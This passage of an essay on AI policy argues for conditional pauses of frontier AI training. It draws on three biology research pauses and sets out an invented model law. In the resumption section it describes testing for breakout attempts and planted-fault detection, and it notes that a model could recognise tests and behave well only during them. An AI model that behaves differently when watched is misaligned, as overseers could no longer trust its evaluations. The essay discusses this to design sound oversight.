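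The judge also needs the power to enforce a decision. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that Amodei's evaluators had no such penalties behind them. The November principles partly address this objection, since they would let the government block a model.

The employees left almost everything open, which probably helped them get signatures. Meta's chief scientist signed even though Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown. One OpenAI signatory added a personal comment that the world must coordinate to slow the race, which others may not have been willing to sign. Nobody can fairly accuse the signatories of a false alarm, but readers can't tell from their statement when they would want the government to use the tools.

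*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that as long as nobody knows what "pacing" means, opponents can accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. Leicht also expects frightened politicians to do something crude, such as shutting down a company or two, if no better plan is ready. He distinguishes limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. An advocate can remove much of the confusion by saying which of these they want.

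### How three pauses in biology began and ended

Biologists have paused dangerous research several times, so their experience is a useful check on these drafts.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. Nobody had been hurt, but new techniques were making the work much easier. The letter also proposed an international meeting early the next year. At that meeting, in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment.

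Two teams had created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and many people feared an accident or a terrorist attack. In January 2012, thirty-nine flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed it. They ended the pause a year later, after deciding that several countries had suitable rules, but said researchers in countries without such rules, including the US, should keep waiting.

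In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for *gain-of-function* experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. That summer federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. A group of scientists including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had also called for limits on such experiments. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new system for reviewing this research.

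| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | Gain-of-function funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New techniques and a feared hazard | Two alarming experiments | Laboratory accidents and public criticism |
| Intended length | Until the hazards were better understood, with a meeting planned for early 1975 | 60 days | Until the government adopted a new policy |
| Actual length | 7 months | 12 months | 38 months |
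| Resumption condition | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | None at first, later suitable national rules | A new federal policy |
| Callers' standing afterwards | Mostly high, though one signatory, James Watson, came to regret the letter | The researchers kept their careers, but the dispute returned | Lipsitch later helped to lead a US government centre for forecasting epidemics |

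The recombinant DNA pause ended roughly on time, partly because the people who called for it had scheduled a meeting to decide what came next. The H5N1 researchers set an end date but no condition for resuming, and their pause lasted six times as long as planned. The US government made resumption depend on a condition, with no deadline, and took more than three years to meet it. An advocate should therefore set both a date and a condition, and name someone other than the paused researchers to decide whether work can resume.

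The fears of 1974 largely did not come true, but the scientists who raised them kept their reputations. Berg shared a Nobel Prize in 1980 for his work on DNA. He and his colleagues had asked for a short delay to a few experiments and had postponed some of their own work, so the false alarm did little damage. But they lost some control of the issue in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on some recombinant DNA work for several months.

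These careers are weak evidence about what generally happens to people who call for a slowdown, since eminent scientists can survive mistakes that might ruin a campaigner. Biology was also easier to pause because the work took place in fairly few laboratories, many of which depended on government grants, whereas AI companies pay for their own research and compete for customers.

### Deciding how a pause ends

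If nobody yet knows what would make AI safe enough, a call can set a fixed length for the pause and require a body, created at its start, to publish the conditions for resuming before the pause ends. This avoids guessing at the right test. It works only if the call also specifies what happens if the body misses its deadline.

Some advocates want a pause to end if others don't join. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious. If talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a similar plan for one company, which would move its researchers to alignment and product work and resume training if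 its rivals didn't follow. This condition limits how far a lone company can fall behind, but rivals would also know that they could end the pause by refusing to join.

At the other extreme, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* has no end date, though members would review it every three years. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. PauseAI accepted in 2024 that alignment may be impossible, in which case it would never allow the most powerful systems.

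Critics worry that a pause meant to be temporary would become permanent. Grace thinks this is unlikely, writing in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that if the technology is so good, people probably won't forget about it. The three pauses in biology give her some support, since all of them ended, including the gain-of-function pause, which had no planned end date. Leicht worries instead that developers would halt progress and then resume it in a worse position. An advocate can reduce that risk by saying what should happen to chips, rival developers and new training methods during the pause.

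### A worked conditional call

The following call is an invented example, with numbers included to show what a complete text looks like. It uses the sign of lost control suggested earlier, that people approve most changes to AI systems without reading them.

> *Illustrative call, 4 January 2027*
>
> We ask Congress to pass a law this year that will pause frontier AI training if the event below occurs. We are not asking for a pause today, but we do not think that everything short of this event is safe.
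>
> *Trigger.* By 31 December 2027, the panel finds that two conditions are met at the same US frontier developer. First, on the panel's central estimate, AI has at least doubled the developer's pace of progress over the previous six months. Second, in the latest month, people approved more than half of the changes to the developer's training code without reading them. A share too close to call counts as more than half. If a developer refuses access, the panel will treat both conditions as met.
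>
> *Judge.* The National Academy of Sciences appoints a panel of five. No member may own shares in an AI developer or have worked for one in the past three years. The panel decides by majority within 30 days of receiving the evidence and publishes its reasons.
>
> *What stops.* US developers stop training any general model to be more capable than their best existing one, including by reinforcement learning. They may still sell existing models, study safety and build narrow systems for uses such as medicine.
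>
> *Duration.* The pause starts within 30 days of the finding and lasts at least six months. It ends after 18 months unless Congress extends it.
>
> *Purpose.* Developers improve their methods for checking AI's work, and the government seeks a matching pause in China.
>
> *Resumption.* After six months, a developer may restart once the panel confirms that its checks catch at least 95 percent of the faults that testers secretly plant in its code, and that its best model makes no attempt to break out of its permitted environment in 3,000 realistic trials.
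>
> *Early end.* The pause ends for everyone if the panel finds that a developer outside it has caught up and will not join.
>
> *Review.* On 31 January 2028 we will publish whether the trigger occurred, what we got wrong and whether we still want this law.

Under the call, Congress would pass the law before the trigger is met, because legislating takes time. If the panel received its evidence at the end of 2027 and Congress then took 12 months to act, the pause would start at the end of 2028, nine months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. With the law already in place, the pause would start within about 60 days.

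The panel would need only a random sample of 400 changes to a company's code to estimate the share that no person had read to within about five percentage points. Because of that margin, the call includes a rule for close results. The speed-up is much harder to measure, as METR's wide range for Anthropic showed, so critics would probably attack that half of the trigger first.

The figure of 3,000 trials comes from a similar calculation. If a model tried to break out once in every 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no attempt in 3,000 would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. Seeing no attempts would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a model that recognised the trials as tests might behave well only during them, so testers would have to base them closely on real work.

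An advocate can change these terms to match their beliefs. Someone who thinks any further training could be fatal should remove the provision for ending the pause early, because letting everyone resume would be worse than falling behind. Someone more worried about China might shorten the pause. Like most American proposals, the call would probably need the president's signature, which is a weakness.

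### After the call

If the review date arrives and the trigger hasn't occurred, the advocate should publish the measurements and say whether they have lowered the advocate's estimate of the danger. An advocate who made a conditional call loses little trust by doing this, having never predicted when the trigger would occur. But if companies refused to share the data, and no law counted that refusal as meeting the trigger, the advocate should report that nobody knows whether it occurred. Anyone who changes the trigger should publish the old and new wording side by side, with reasons, before the next results come in. Otherwise the change will look like an attempt to avoid being wrong.

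The trigger may instead occur without anyone acting on it. The advocate should then publish the panel's finding within days, together with a list of the companies and officials who had promised to respond. The call becomes unconditional, and the advocate should say so instead of naming a new, more alarming trigger. It also helps to have a smaller demand ready, such as compulsory incident reports, because politicians who reject a pause may accept less. The advocate still shouldn't claim that disaster is certain. The trigger showed that the danger had grown, and the lack of a response doesn't strengthen that evidence.

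If an alarm proves false, whether because somebody measured badly or because the event turned out to be harmless, the advocate should publish a correction as prominently as the call and ask for the pause to end early. The correction should explain which assumption failed and estimate the losses the pause caused. US officials did something similar with recombinant DNA research, relaxing their safety rules as evidence accumulated that most of the work was less dangerous than scientists had feared.

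If nothing goes wrong during a pause, that doesn't show the alarm was false, since the pause may have prevented the harm. People wrongly drew that conclusion about the millennium bug. Advocates can make this error less likely by recording beforehand what they expect to happen without a pause, and which faults they expect researchers to find during one. If researchers look hard and find none of them, that counts against the call.

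### Whether a trigger permits everything below it

Some advocates of an immediate halt think conditional calls do harm, because they let a company that hasn't reached the trigger claim that even its critics have no objection yet, and let politicians put off a decision. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an alarm achieves nothing if people treat it as a reason to wait for another one. In the notes to their draft treaty, they also advise against smaller steps that only keep open the option of stopping, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer.

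Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous capability, so a trigger may be reached only after a company has trained a dangerous model. Governments would then need more intrusive measures, because they would have to control how people use that model as well as the training of new ones. Irving doubts that companies would act on a conditional promise, because they would have to respond to ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

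Wording can partly address this. The worked call says that development below the trigger isn't necessarily safe, and an advocate can demand testing, incident reports and access for evaluators immediately. Amodei takes a similar approach to legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability for harm. Likewise, a company that stays below a trigger should still have to answer for what its models do.

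Another problem with the objection is that without a conditional pause, companies would in most cases carry on with no agreed stopping point rather than pause immediately. In those cases a trigger removes no existing restraint, and it makes it harder for a politician who accepted it to say later that the evidence is still too weak.

That reply doesn't help an advocate who already believes the evidence justifies a halt. A conditional call would misstate their view and delay the halt they want. They should ask for the halt now and state the conditions for ending it, even if they also support a conditional law as the best that Congress is likely to pass.
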